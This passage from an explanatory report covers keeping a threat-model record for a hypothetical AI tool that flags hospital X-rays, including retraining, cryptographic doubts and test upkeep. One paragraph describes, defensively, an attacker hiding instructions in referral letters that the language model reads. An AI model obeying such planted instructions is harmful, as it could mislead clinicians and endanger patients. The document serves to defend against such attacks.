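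- Supporting claim 3: the team has searched thoroughly for other threats. Evidence: a comparison with a list that a second team made separately.

The coverage record provides most of the evidence for the first two supporting claims but almost none for the third, because it can't include threats that nobody thought of. The missing entry on stolen X-rays is evidence against the third claim.

A reviewer who doubts the top claim can look for its weakest support, which is probably threat 7. The developer could respond by running the March test early, adding another measure, or narrowing the scope condition to exclude insiders at partner hospitals. The narrower claim would be easier to defend, but a hospital would have less reason to rely on it, since those insiders would still have access to the training data.

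People who write assurance cases usually want the top claim to be true, so they may collect only the evidence that supports it. One remedy is to have a colleague argue that the claim is false. The colleague can start with the "reopens when" column, because each event listed there would undermine part of the argument.

### Updating the record

Suppose the developer retrains the flagging model on new images. The evidence for threat 3 drops from a test result to a design argument until someone repeats the test, so the number of tested threats falls from six to five. Threat 7 also reopens, because the new images could include doctored ones. The signature check and the drills do not depend on the model's weights, so those tests still count. Without reopening events, the team would have to recheck every entry or guess which ones the retraining affected.

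A new data source can leave bigger gaps in the record. If release 4 lets the language model read referral letters, an attacker can hide instructions in one. Tarn's measure against threat 4 blanks out text in images, so it doesn't stop this attack, and the 400 attacks in the test don't show how the model would respond to instructions in a letter. The team needs to add an entry for this attack, with its own measure. The letters may also contain private details that the model hadn't seen before and could repeat in a draft.

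An assumption can become false even if the product stays the same. Suppose one hospital falls behind, and X-rays that Tarn hasn't flagged now wait three days for a radiologist. Assumption A is then false at that hospital, and an emergency that Tarn misses under threat 3 could wait three days instead of one. Nothing in Tarn's software would show this, so someone has to be responsible for the assumption and check the hospital's reading times, perhaps once a month.

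Assumption B came into doubt on December 5, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found mathematical flaws in some of the cryptography used on the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, and they did not name the affected methods. They also said the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

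Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had published guidance for operators of the government's most sensitive networks. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the guidance told them to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some that many websites use.

Tarn's developer can't tell from the announcement whether ECDSA is affected, so it should mark Assumption B as "in doubt" and reopen threats 1, 2 and 5, which all depend on signatures or certificates. The test result for threat 1 is still accurate, since the testers failed to load an altered file without a valid signature. But they couldn't forge a signature, and the developer now has less reason to assume that nobody can.

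The obvious response is to add a post-quantum signature. The copies of Tarn already in hospitals accept only the old signature, so the update that lets them check the new one has to be signed with the old one. If the developer waits until attackers can forge the old signature, hospitals won't be able to tell the real update from a fake. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes the ability to switch algorithms, rather than faith in any single one, as the real measure of readiness. The entry for threat 1 could therefore include how long it would take to replace the signing method at every hospital.

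Threat 2 is harder because the hospital's other machines need to change too. *Critical Medical Devices Unable to Support PQC Transition* (Coker, 2026) reports that the security company Forescout found that only 6% of connected medical devices can support post-quantum cryptography. If the hospital's machines are among the other 94%, Tarn's developer can't solve the problem alone. The hospital might have to put a newer gateway in front of them, and until it does, the threat should be recorded as a residual risk.

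The news also affects the threat that the team forgot to list. An attacker can record encrypted X-rays today and read them once the encryption fails, whereas a signature forged later can't change an update that a hospital has already installed safely. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the agency's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications. The warning concerns national security and isn't evidence that anyone is collecting X-rays. But medical records stay sensitive for decades, and *Eight tech firms back faster quantum-safe encryption. Where should healthcare start?* (Deans, 2026) puts long-lived patient records at the centre of the transition to quantum-safe encryption. Tarn's team should add the missing threat and include recorded traffic in it.

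### Does the record become paperwork?

Tarn's record has nine fields for each of 12 threats, so there are 108 entries to keep accurate. Some of the practitioners whom Jamil and colleagues interviewed updated their threat models only as a formality, and the same could easily happen to a table this size.

ASPR's *Cyber Safety Is Patient Safety* (2026), a blog post from the US health department's emergency preparedness agency, says that the fundamentals still matter most and points organisations with limited resources to measures such as multi-factor login, an equipment inventory, prompt patching and an incident plan. A small company that hasn't taken these measures would probably protect patients better by spending its time on them than on perfecting its table.

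MITRE and MDIC insist that a threat model is not "a paperwork exercise to check a compliance box", and they suggest ways to tell whether a team's model has become one. The team can ask whether the analysis has changed the design, how many issues in its development tracker came from it, and whether the people who approve risks ever give useful feedback. The outside testers' success with release 1 would count in Tarn's favour because it led to a change in the product. If a year passes and the record hasn't changed the design, a test or an instruction to hospitals, the team is probably keeping it only for the regulator.

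Some of the upkeep can happen automatically. For example, the developer's build system could block the release of new weights until someone has repeated the test for threat 3, so nobody would have to remember to open the table after retraining. A person still has to keep track of a hospital's reading delays and news about cryptography.

A small team can also shorten the record by describing the patient harm once for a group of similar threats, or by leaving minor rejected measures in the development tracker. The owner and the reopening event should be the last fields it cuts, because without them nobody knows when to look at an entry again.

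The team should also test the measures from time to time. MITRE and MDIC point out that people often don't notice when a detection measure breaks. For threat 6, the hospital IT manager could disconnect Tarn at a quiet hour and check whether the list returns to order of arrival and who receives the alert. If the alert goes to the mailbox of someone who left last year, the measure doesn't work, but the hospital can fix it before an attack.
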